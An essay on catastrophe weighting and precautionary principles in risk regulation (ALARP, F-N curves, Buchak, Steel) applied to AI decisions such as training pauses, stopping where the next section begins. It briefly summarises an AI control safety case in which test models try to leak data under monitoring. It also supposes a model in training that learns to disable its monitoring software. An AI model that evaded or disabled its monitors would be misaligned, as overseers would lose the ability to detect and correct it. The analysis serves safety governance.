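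Under ALARP, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and later withdrew, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. A gas detector expected to prevent 0.01 deaths a year for 30 years would prevent 0.3 deaths, worth £495,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it if it cost more. HSE multiplied the benefit by a factor that started at 1 for risks just above the broadly acceptable region and rose near the unacceptable region, to 10 according to one suggestion. The operator of a very dangerous plant might therefore have to pay up to £4.95 million for the same detector.

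This factor gives extra weight to safety in general, not specifically to large accidents. It depends on how high the risk already is, so it can apply to a machine that threatens one worker as well as to a tank that threatens a town.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) doesn't judge extreme outcomes by expected value alone. It believes society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, "however small the likelihood". But it also warns that rules based on worst cases can have little to do with reality, cause needless alarm and produce benefits at a disproportionate cost.

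Public reaction can matter more than either calculation. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. Few people had died in such activities before, and the government normally licensed only much more dangerous work, such as making explosives. But a public consultation showed that people wanted stricter rules, and from 1996 commercial providers of certain adventure activities for young people needed a license.

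### The F-N curve

Engineers use an F-N curve to judge accidents that could kill many people at once. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths. To draw the curve for a plant, an engineer lists the possible accidents, estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill, and, for each value of N, adds up the frequencies of all accidents with at least N deaths.

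The engineer compares this curve with a limit, usually of the form F(N) = k/N^a. The constant k sets how strict the limit is overall, and the exponent a sets how quickly it tightens as accidents get larger. If a = 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, so the limit gives no extra weight to large accidents. If a = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, so the limit is catastrophe-averse, meaning that it gives large accidents extra weight.

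HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Drawing a line through this single point requires choosing the exponent a. The later guidance for chemical sites assumed a = 1, which gives k = 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01. With a = 2, the same point would give k = 50² ÷ 5,000 = 0.5. The Dutch guideline, as TU Delft reports it, had a = 2 and k = 0.001.

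Suppose a plant could have three kinds of accident. The first kills 10 people and happens once in 2,000 years, the second kills 100 and happens once in 20,000 years, and the third kills 1,000 and happens once in 200,000 years. All three have the same expected loss of 0.005 deaths a year.

| Accidents with at least this many deaths | Invented plant | Limit through HSE's point, a = 1 | Limit through HSE's point, a = 2 | Dutch guideline, a = 2 |
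|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,800 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 18,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |

If the line through HSE's point has a = 1, the plant meets the limit at every death toll. If a = 2, it passes easily at 10 deaths, narrowly fails at 100 and exceeds the limit by a factor of ten at 1,000. The plant exceeds the Dutch guideline by a factor of about 55 at 10 deaths and 5,000 at 1,000 deaths. Two engineers could therefore agree on how often accidents of each size would happen and still disagree about whether the plant should operate.

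The limits come from political judgments. HSE based its criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. In the late 2000s, HSE estimated that about 50 of the UK's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion. Even so, its policy was not to force operators to reduce a risk that was too high only because of the number of people who might die together, though it encouraged cheap improvements.

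The Dutch line wasn't a strict legal limit either. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide by a Dutch network of safety experts, describes it as an orientation value that left municipalities some freedom. An official evaluation found that F-N curves meant little to administrators and citizens, so a law that took effect in 2024 replaced the approach with zones where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. According to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), the law no longer prescribes the curve, but authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people.

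Catastrophe aversion can also take a milder form. A committee that advised the Dutch government on flood defenses proposed limiting the sum of the expected number of deaths a year and three times the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly toll varies around its average. A 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths both have an expected loss of 0.01 deaths a year, but their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. The committee's formula gives 0.31 for the small accident and 3.01 for the large one. The large accident therefore counts about 10 times as much as the small one, compared with 100 times as much when a = 2.

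### Reasons for the extra weight

The most common argument is that a large accident disrupts society in ways that scattered deaths do not. LPVL treats the risk of many simultaneous deaths as a measure of this disruption. If 1,000 people die in one town on the same day, hospitals may run out of beds, and schools and businesses may lose much of their staff. Towns can usually cope when the same number of deaths is spread across a whole country over a year.

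A large accident can also destroy trust in a technology or in the officials who supervise it. Some of the damage may be irreversible. HSE gives more weight to hazards that could affect future generations. A disaster that kills every expert in a field or destroys a whole community leaves fewer people to rebuild.

These are good reasons to take large accidents seriously, but they do not show that a death matters more when many others die at the same time. A full hospital causes further deaths, but an analyst can add them to the total, along with the cost of closing safe power plants after the public loses confidence in them. Anyone who adds these effects and also applies a = 2 may count them twice. The exponent is best understood as a shortcut for consequences that nobody has worked out in detail, so its size should depend on those consequences.

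### The case against catastrophe aversion

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff examined proposals to treat an accident's impact on society as proportional to N^a, where N is the number of deaths and a is usually above 1. They concluded that there was too little evidence to justify using any function of the number of deaths. One reason is that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it changed how Americans saw nuclear power. A bus crash that kills 30 people may change very little, because everyone already knows that buses crash.

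This objection weakens the case for the exponent, but it doesn't support counting only expected deaths, because an accident that kills nobody can be very important. We might learn more about future danger from an AI model that escapes its developer's control and does no damage than from a fatal accident with a familiar cause.

Another problem is that many people do not show the aversion that the exponent represents. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies from psychology, behavioral economics and the decision sciences, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

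Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for bringing the possible losses closer together without changing their average. A catastrophe-averse person would choose 50 certain deaths over a coin toss between no deaths and 100. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 people. When they described one response as leading to 400 certain deaths, 78 percent preferred a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. But when they described the same outcome as saving 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to the gamble. Because the majority preference reversed with the wording, such preferences are weak support for any particular exponent for weighting large accidents.

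This evidence matters because supporters often justify the extra weight by appealing to public opinion. TU Delft, for example, justifies a = 2 by the public's aversion to large numbers of deaths. If the public does not reliably have this aversion, supporters need a different defense of the rule. Preference studies can show that a government is wrong about what its citizens want, though they cannot settle what it ought to do.

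Catastrophe aversion can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can remove only one of two hazards. The first has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 100 people, which averages one death a year. The second kills five people a year in separate accidents. With a = 2, the large accident scores 0.01 × 100² = 100, while the five single deaths score 5 × 1² = 5. The regulator would therefore remove the first hazard, and four more people would die in an average year than if it had removed the second. This choice makes sense only if preventing the shock of a large accident is worth those four lives.

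In some areas, engineers have moved away from giving large accidents extra weight. After research questioned explicit aversion to large accidents, HSE told its inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths. In the thesis *How safe is safe enough?* (2008), Jongejan notes that the Netherlands gave extra weight to large accidents at chemical plants but counted every death equally in its cost-benefit analyses of flood defenses. Since both policies came from the same government, differences between professions or national cultures can hardly explain the contrast.

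### Risk aversion in decision theory

Philosophers have a different way to give extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility, in which a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements, each multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. For a choice with two outcomes, the value is

worst + r(q) × (best − worst),

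where q is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², the person is risk-averse, because the chance of a better outcome counts for less than its probability.

Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* compares two bird reserves. One would certainly protect 10 new species, while the other has a 60 percent chance of protecting 20 and a 40 percent chance of protecting none. The second has the higher expected value, 12 species compared with 10. But a risk-averse person who squares the probability of the better outcome, r(q) = q², would value the second at only 0.6² × 20 = 7.2 species and choose the first. Many people would make that choice, and it doesn't seem unreasonable.

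This theory gives rare disasters much less extra weight than the Dutch guideline does. If a disaster has probability p, the probability of avoiding it is 1 − p, and r(q) = q² gives the disaster a weight of 1 − (1 − p)², which is about 2p when p is small. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people then counts as 19,990 deaths instead of 10,000. This weight does not depend on how many people the pandemic would kill. The Dutch guideline, with a = 2, weights each death in proportion to the total number of deaths, so each death in the pandemic counts ten million times as much as a death in an accident that kills one person.

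A more extreme function could increase the weight, but it would also require absurd caution elsewhere. Multiplying the weight of a very rare disaster by 1,000 would take roughly r(q) = q^1000. A 99 percent chance of a good result would then have a weight of about 0.00004, so someone who followed this rule would avoid even everyday risks such as crossing a road. "Risk aversion" can therefore mean quite different things to an engineer and a philosopher, and two people who both call themselves risk-averse may rank a pandemic very differently.

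### Can risk aversion count against preventing extinction?

Extinction may not be the worst outcome for humanity, so giving extra weight to the worst outcomes may not mean trying to prevent it. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, Pettigrew considers longtermists, who think we should devote much of our resources to making a long and happy future more likely. Most ways of doing this also make a long and miserable future more likely, though by a smaller amount. They can still be worthwhile if the goal is to maximize expected utility. But Pettigrew shows that, with the same probabilities and utilities, hastening extinction can be the better choice under a risk-averse theory.

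In a simplified example with invented figures, a long miserable future has a value of −1, extinction 0 and a long happy future +1. If humanity survives, the future has a 60 percent chance of being happy and a 40 percent chance of being miserable. Survival then has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than extinction. If the chance of a happy future is instead weighted by r(q) = q², survival has a value of −1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28, which is worse than extinction. The result depends heavily on the odds, since the same rule would favor survival if the chance of a happy future were above about 71 percent.

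Pettigrew also argues that morality requires a risk-averse theory. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* describes a related view of Buchak's, that we should avoid risk by default when we choose for other people. A doctor, for example, might avoid a gamble with a patient's life that some patients would accept for themselves. Still, Pettigrew expects many readers to treat the conclusion about extinction as proof that one of the premises is wrong, and takes no position on what we should conclude.

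One reply, from *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, is that our choices affect which people will exist in the future and how they will feel about risk, so we cannot simply look up their attitudes and choose accordingly. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* adds that no known principle plausibly combines different people's risk attitudes when some of those people exist in only some of the outcomes.

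*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* also makes the more practical objection that, even if we should be very risk-averse, we might do better to reduce the dangers future people will face than to prevent those people from existing. This seems right as a guide to action, because someone who fears a miserable future could, for example, work to prevent permanent dictatorship. Pettigrew's argument still weakens a common assumption in the debate about AI, that a more cautious person must give higher priority to preventing extinction. This assumption holds only if nothing worse than extinction is likely enough to matter.

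### Applying these tools to AI

The F-N curve gives strange results for the largest AI hazards. If the neutral line through HSE's point continued to 8 billion deaths, the maximum tolerable frequency would be 0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 per year, or about once in 800 billion years. Under the Dutch guideline, it would be about once in 64 billion trillion years. Even a skeptic's estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI per century would be 8,000 times the neutral line's limit. The technology would therefore fail the criterion on the estimates of skeptics and worriers alike, and no test could show that a developer had met it. HSE never meant its criterion for such cases, and the calculation shows why borrowing the numbers would be a mistake.

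AI companies could still set their own limits. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung draw on other industries to ask how companies should decide whether to develop or release the most capable models. They distinguish three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for instance by capping the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through producing a pathogen. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train the model.

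Companies that had set limits by 2024 defined them by capabilities. These are easier to test, but they leave unclear why a particular capability is too dangerous. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, use that decision to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds in practice. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies could use them more directly. This approach is sensible, though estimating the probability of harm from a capability remains a matter of judgment. A company would also have to choose something like the exponent a, because a limit for attacks that kill 1,000 people does not determine the limit for attacks that kill a million.

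Other engineers who study AI object to starting with distant catastrophes. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe draws on decades of experience with accidents in automated systems to argue that developers cannot make AI safe by changing the model alone, and must also examine how people use it and the institutions around it. An accurate diagnostic model could still harm patients if a hospital's doctors have no time to check its results. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of replacing established safety methods with vague alternatives. They say these groups use speculative existential risks and talk of an arms race to justify looser standards for military AI, and they want AI to meet the thresholds that already apply to other safety-critical systems.

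Both works belong to the engineering tradition, but neither gives extra weight to the largest accidents when ranking hazards. They focus on failures that investigators can trace in real systems. This approach works well for finding faults that recur, but it could miss a type of accident that has no close precedent.

Another option is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of Britain's most hazardous chemical sites already write something similar. They must show in a safety report that they have taken all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and HSE suggested that they ask what more they could do and why they had not done it. An AI company could answer both questions without knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe. HSE also expects operators to at least follow authoritative good practice, which would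 be harder for an AI company because AI developers have had little time to establish any.

*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes how a developer might argue that an AI agent working inside the company will not leak sensitive data. Testers build models that try to steal data in an imitation of the company's systems. The developer must show that the testers brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that safeguards such as monitoring work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining probability of a leak is cautious. This argument covers one danger in one setting, so a developer with limited staff would still have to decide whether its next safety case should address biological weapons or the medical advice its model gives every day.

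## What do weak and strong precautionary principles say about AI?

Calculating an expected loss requires a probability, and drawing an F-N curve requires an estimated frequency for every accident. For some AI hazards, nobody has estimates that other experts would trust. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with serious threats before the evidence is conclusive. Weak versions permit protective measures, while strong versions require them.

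The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for it was regret over cases like asbestos, where regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease. By the time they had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

### The main versions

The usual example of a weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". A government can comply and still do nothing, for example if every available measure costs too much.

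In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network convened 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread in Wisconsin, where they agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The network published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this version, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The "proponent of an activity, rather than the public" must bear the burden of proof. Anyone who applies the principle must also examine all the alternatives, including taking no action.

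How demanding this is depends on what counts as a precautionary measure, since either a warning label or a ban might satisfy the wording. Other versions are stricter. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature suggested that activities should not go ahead when people do not fully understand their possible harmful effects. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses a version by the risk researcher Terje Aven that is stronger than Rio's because it does not limit the required precautions to cost-effective ones.

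A third version applies to catastrophes and uses maximin, a rule from decision theory for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying the rule requires ranking the outcomes but not estimating their probabilities. On its own, the rule is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Following maximin means choosing the first, because 6 is more than 5, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15.

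In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed limiting maximin to choices that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate would be extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
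4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, in which a homeowner gives up a small sum to rule out a loss that could ruin them. He also thinks the conditions explain the argument over climate change, where people mostly dispute whether the conditions hold, not whether the rule is right.

The conditions make maximin much more plausible but less useful. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that a choice meeting all four conditions is easy, so many rules that usually conflict with maximin would give the same answer. We therefore learn little from such a choice about what to do when a precaution is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precautionary rules cannot be placed on a single scale from weak to strong. That is probably true of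 these rules as a whole, though Rio and Wingspread clearly differ in what they require of a government.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for accepting a worst-case rule. One is aversion to ambiguity, which means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavorable when nobody can give precise ones. The other is risk avoidance, which in Buchak's theory means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Suppose two officials both want to halt an AI project. One thinks the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, and so acts as if it were 1 in 10. The other is sure that it is 1 in 1,000 and finds that too high for a loss of this size. Convincing evidence that the chance is 1 in 100,000 would change the first official's mind, but the second might still want to stop.

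### Applying the versions to three AI decisions

Suppose someone has to decide whether to pause the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), whether to let employers use a hiring system that may be biased, and whether to delay a medical system that might save lives. The principles above were written mainly for the environment and human health, so applying them to hiring means extending them. The Wingspread statement supports this extension, because it calls for a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors".

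| Decision | Rio (weak) | Wingspread (strong) | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of a frontier model | Permits a pause without proof of danger, if the pause is cost-effective | Requires some precaution and puts the burden of proof on the developer | Pause, if pausing rules out the catastrophe; a tie if a rival could still cause it |
| Use a hiring system with suspected bias | Doubt about the bias is no excuse for putting off a cheap audit | The vendor should show that the system is fair | Gardiner's conditions are not met, so other rules should decide |
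| Delay a medical system that might save lives | Gives no clear answer, because both choices threaten serious harm | The burden of proof favors delay, but delay also threatens health | Delay, if a faulty system could kill more people than waiting would |

Under Rio, a government that wants the training pause must show that the threat is serious and the pause is worth its cost, whereas under Wingspread the developer must show that the training is safe. That requirement could halt the work for a long time, because nobody knows how to prove that a model will never do something dangerous.

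Maximin seems to favor a pause even more clearly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and lists the consequences of getting the decision wrong. Humanity could become extinct if governments wrongly continue, whereas governments that wrongly halt forgo economic, medical, scientific and military benefits and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty. Extinction is the worst of these outcomes, so maximin favors the treaty.

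But this result assumes that halting prevents extinction. If a country that refuses to sign could build the same system, extinction is also the worst outcome of signing. The two options then tie under maximin, which gives no reason to choose either, even if signing would make extinction much less likely. Gardiner's second condition is also doubtful, because many governments care a lot about medical progress and military strength. A worst-case argument for a pause is therefore much stronger when every important developer takes part.

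The hiring system can do serious harm without risking a catastrophe. Researchers can measure how often it treats similar applicants differently, as the résumé-screening experiment showed, so Gardiner's first condition is not met and there is no good reason to look only at the worst case. Rio would allow an employer to use the system during an audit, while a strict reading of Wingspread would require the vendor to prove its fairness first. That reading would also require examining the alternative, which is usually a human recruiter who may be biased too.

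The conflict is sharpest for the medical system. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 patients will die this year if hospitals wait. If they use the system, 100 will die if it works and 700 if it has a hidden fault. Under maximin, hospitals should wait, because the worst outcome of using the system is 700 deaths and waiting leads to 500. This would be true even if the chance of a fault were known to be 1 percent, when using the system would lead to 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 700 = 106 expected deaths. In that case, Gardiner's conditions for using maximin would not be met, because the probability would be known and hospitals care very much about saving 400 people.

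Under another rule, minimax regret, the regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have, and the right choice is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. Waiting leads to 400 avoidable deaths if the system would have worked, while using it leads to 200 if it is faulty, so minimax regret favors release where maximin favors delay. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as the formal version of precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits, whereas Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case.

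### Does a strong principle forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong principle gives no guidance. He takes it to require regulation of any activity that might harm health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation also creates risks. A rule that delays the medical system may cause deaths, and so may releasing the system, so the principle forbids both. It also forbids a compromise such as a trial at ten hospitals, which would expose some patients to a possible fault and make others wait.

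Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so a death caused by a new machine seems worse than a death the machine would have prevented. They tend to trust what is natural or familiar. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and may forget that these are improbable or that preventing them has side effects. These habits do not always favor the same side in the dispute over AI, since they could make people too cautious about medical AI but could also lead them to accept ordinary hiring discrimination because they are used to it.

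Sunstein objects to a rule that treats every possible harm as a reason to regulate, but not to spending money on unlikely disasters. Governments spend heavily to reduce the risk of terrorism, and he considers this reasonable even if the probability of an attack is low. In later work he proposed his own precautionary principle, limited to catastrophes.

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006. He argued that every serious version of the principle, taken as a rule for choosing, is inconsistent with reasonable conditions of rational choice. Such a conflict can arise, for example, if a rule always favors the option less likely to end in catastrophe. The rule would reject a medical model that saved a million lives a year, or even a hundred million, if the model raised the yearly probability of a catastrophe by one in a trillion. Under most theories of rational choice,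 a large enough benefit can make up for a small enough increase in risk. If the rule allowed this, it would become an ordinary method of weighing risks against benefits.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alan Randall's reply that Peterson's proof assumes too much. The proof requires a complete list of outcomes, a ranking of them all and an estimate of which are more likely. The precautionary principle is meant for cases where we lack this information, so it is not surprising that the principle does badly when we have it. This reply only partly works for AI. Nobody knows the probability that a new model will help someone start a pandemic, but almost everyone would agree that releasing it without any tests is riskier than releasing it after thorough ones. Even if we can make only rough comparisons like this, a rule that allows no trade-offs is hard to defend.

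Weak versions avoid both objections, but critics consider them trivial. Saying that precautions don't require absolute proof seems pointless, because hardly anyone demands such proof before buying a smoke alarm. Steel calls the combined criticism of weak and strong versions the dilemma objection, because the principle seems either too weak to matter or too strong to follow.

He answers that weak versions restrict which methods a government may use. A government that insists on a cost-benefit analysis will do nothing if the analysis requires numerical probabilities that nobody has. The weak principle rules this out. Its effect on AI policy is modest, because an analyst can often use subjective probabilities, as Shulman and Thornley did. But it would constrain an agency that refused to consider any AI hazard without a record of past accidents.

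### Limits that make the principle usable

Defenders of the precautionary principle often answer the charge of paralysis by requiring a minimum level of evidence. Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the principle, who disagree on much else, seem to agree that precaution is justified only against a realistic possibility of harm. By that standard, a catastrophe scenario with no plausible mechanism would not be enough to stop a training run.

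Steel shows that this limit does not solve the problem by itself, because the principle still contradicts itself whenever the risks of acting and of delaying both meet the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of a million deaths. If the medical model has a 2 percent chance of causing that many deaths, the principle recommends delay. If delay also has a 2 percent chance of causing a million deaths because a treatment arrives too late, the principle recommends against delay too.

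A minimum probability can also be hard to apply. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a precautionary principle for AI welfare, that people should take fairly cheap measures to reduce suffering in any AI that has a significant probability of being sentient. But researchers disagree about which features are signs of consciousness, how much weight each one deserves and whether they apply to AI. If they cannot tell whether a system meets the minimum, they cannot use the principle to decide whether to act. The same could happen with a frontier model if experts cannot agree on whether a test result is evidence of danger.

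Other replies try to treat the two sides differently. Per Sandin suggests that precaution makes sense in relation to one danger prominent in the context. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, even though the drugs may encourage resistant bacteria. Steel objects that a sensible policy on antibiotics has to consider resistance. A medical regulator who looked only at software faults would make the same mistake of ignoring other dangers.

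Some philosophers argue instead that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. This would explain why a company should not release a dangerous product even if it might help people. But Steel points out that government regulation is also an action that can cause harm. The argument may therefore give a developer a reason to hold back a product without showing that a government should block its release.

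The legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a rule about who must provide evidence of safety. Companies usually know more about their products than the public does, and requiring them to provide the evidence gives them a reason to study the dangers. This seems sensible for AI, since a developer can test a model before outsiders see it. The standard of proof determines how demanding the rule is. A developer could reasonably show that a hiring system treats similar applicants alike, but not that a frontier model is free of every possible danger.

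The most useful limit is proportionality, which means that a precaution should match how plausible and severe the threat is. Alone, this only means that a regulator need not ban everything, but a milder measure can still have harmful effects that trigger the principle. Steel therefore divides proportionality into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, we should prefer the least costly one.

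Steel lets the details of the precautionary principle vary with the case. Each version specifies how much evidence is needed, what kind of harm counts and what precaution follows. One very strict version would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. It would ban training frontier AI, because training might lead to extinction. But it would also rule out that ban, because the ban might lead to extinction too, for instance if humanity then faced a natural pandemic without a treatment that AI would have discovered. This version therefore cannot justify the ban.

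A version that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism might do better, and advocates and opponents of a pause would at least be arguing about evidence that both could examine. An advocate could describe how a model might help someone produce a pathogen and point to tests in which it gave such help. An opponent would have to describe an equally plausible way for the pause to cause a catastrophe, perhaps by arguing that a less careful rival would take the lead. If that argument succeeded, a pause by one company would fail the consistency test, but a pause by all of them might pass.

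Suppose a good trial suggests that many patients will die if the medical system is delayed, and engineers have found a plausible fault that could kill as many. A precautionary principle triggered by either kind of evidence cannot justify delaying the system completely or releasing it everywhere at once. It could justify a gradual release if doctors check every result and the expected harm from both the fault and the remaining wait is then too small to trigger the principle. Efficiency then favors the cheapest form of checking that keeps the harm that low. For the hiring system, efficiency probably favors an audit over a ban.

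These requirements answer Sunstein's objection, but anyone applying them has to judge how plausible and how severe each threat is, including threats created by the precaution. Two experts can therefore endorse the same principle and reach opposite conclusions about a pause. They can use Steel's version to find the source of their disagreement, but not to resolve it.

### How people have used the principle in AI debates

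Many early arguments about applying the precautionary principle to AI came from the principle's opponents. In 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a list of ten ways they thought the principle undermined progress in AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites the list among works by critics who think that regulating AI for safety would slow innovation and reduce its benefits. The list came out before ChatGPT and the public dispute over extinction, so it is better read as history than as a reply to current arguments.

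Druzin and colleagues argue the opposite, that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They sort threats into three groups: those that scientists agree exist, those that scientists accept as possible but cannot estimate, and those whose existence scientists dispute. They place extinction from AI in the third group and argue that precaution still applies. In their view, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment. They combine this principle with the right to life in human rights law and conclude that states must take active steps against a threat to everyone's life, even without scientific certainty.

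Each step of the argument is open to challenge. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the principle binds states that have not accepted it in a treaty, and some versions permit states to act without requiring them to. The Rio Declaration limits the principle to cost-effective measures, so that version cannot require a state to pause AI development regardless of cost. The argument is more convincing as a case for some regulation, such as compulsory safety tests, than for any particular regulation.

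An objection to California's proposed law on frontier models helps test whether the weak principle is trivial. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the bill would make developers speculate about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". Druzin and colleagues see this as an appeal to scientific uncertainty. If the group meant only that nobody had proved the danger, its argument would fail even under the Rio Declaration's weak principle. But if it meant that there was no credible evidence, it was asking for a realistic threat, which supporters of the principle also accept as a requirement.

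Economists have given a different reason for precaution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work), cites earlier research in which deep uncertainty about catastrophes justifies aggressive precaution because ordinary expected-utility calculations break down. This supports caution by society as a whole, but a single company may still not be cautious, because it may gain most of the profit while everyone shares the danger.

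*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) deals with "unknown unknowns", outcomes that nobody has thought of. The analyst lists the possible states of the world and adds a residual state for everything missing from the list. Each state gets a weight for how fully it belongs among the possibilities. The analyst should choose the safe option if its smallest advantage in the residual state, multiplied by that state's weight, exceeds the risky option's weighted advantage in the listed states.

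Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a new model is better than waiting by 10 units across all the listed states. The residual state has a weight of 0.05, and waiting is better there by at least 300 units. Waiting is then the better choice overall, because 0.05 × 300 = 15, which exceeds 10. If the weight were 0.02, the product would be 6 and release would be better. The argument depends on most surprises being unpleasant, and people could reasonably disagree about this for AI. A surprise might be a new way to misuse a model or a cure for a disease. The method makes this judgment explicit, but someone still has to choose the numbers.

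### When developers pause training

In its open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute warned that companies were racing to build AI systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It did not claim that a particular model had a dangerous fault. The Rio principle would have permitted the six-month pause the letter proposed if the pause was cost-effective. Under the Wingspread principle, developers would have had to show why it was unnecessary. Druzin and colleagues note that no pause followed.

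A pause after a known failure is easier to justify. Suppose a developer finds that a model in training has learned to disable the software that monitors it. Ordinary safety engineering would recommend stopping the training run and repairing the fault. The developer hardly needs a precautionary principle to justify this, because it has direct evidence of a problem and an inexpensive remedy.

The principle matters if the developer also stops training other models that have shown no such fault, because it is then acting on the possibility that they share the weakness. This fits the Rio Declaration as long as the cost is reasonable. Under Steel's consistency requirement, the developer would have to consider whether the longer pause creates a comparable danger, for example by delaying work on better monitoring. Under the efficiency requirement, it would have to consider whether it could get the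 same protection by stopping only the models with a similar design or by cutting the models' access to outside systems.

The developer's grounds for resuming training are a better clue to which version of the principle it is using than the length of the pause. If it restarts once its managers think the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, it follows something close to Rio. Wingspread would require it to produce evidence of safety that outsiders could accept. Maximin would allow it to restart only if the repair removed every realistic route to a catastrophe, or if continuing to wait could end just as badly. Resuming after a short pause while some risk of catastrophe remains therefore does not fit maximin well, even if the original failure was alarming.

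## What can counts of AI incidents show about rare catastrophes?

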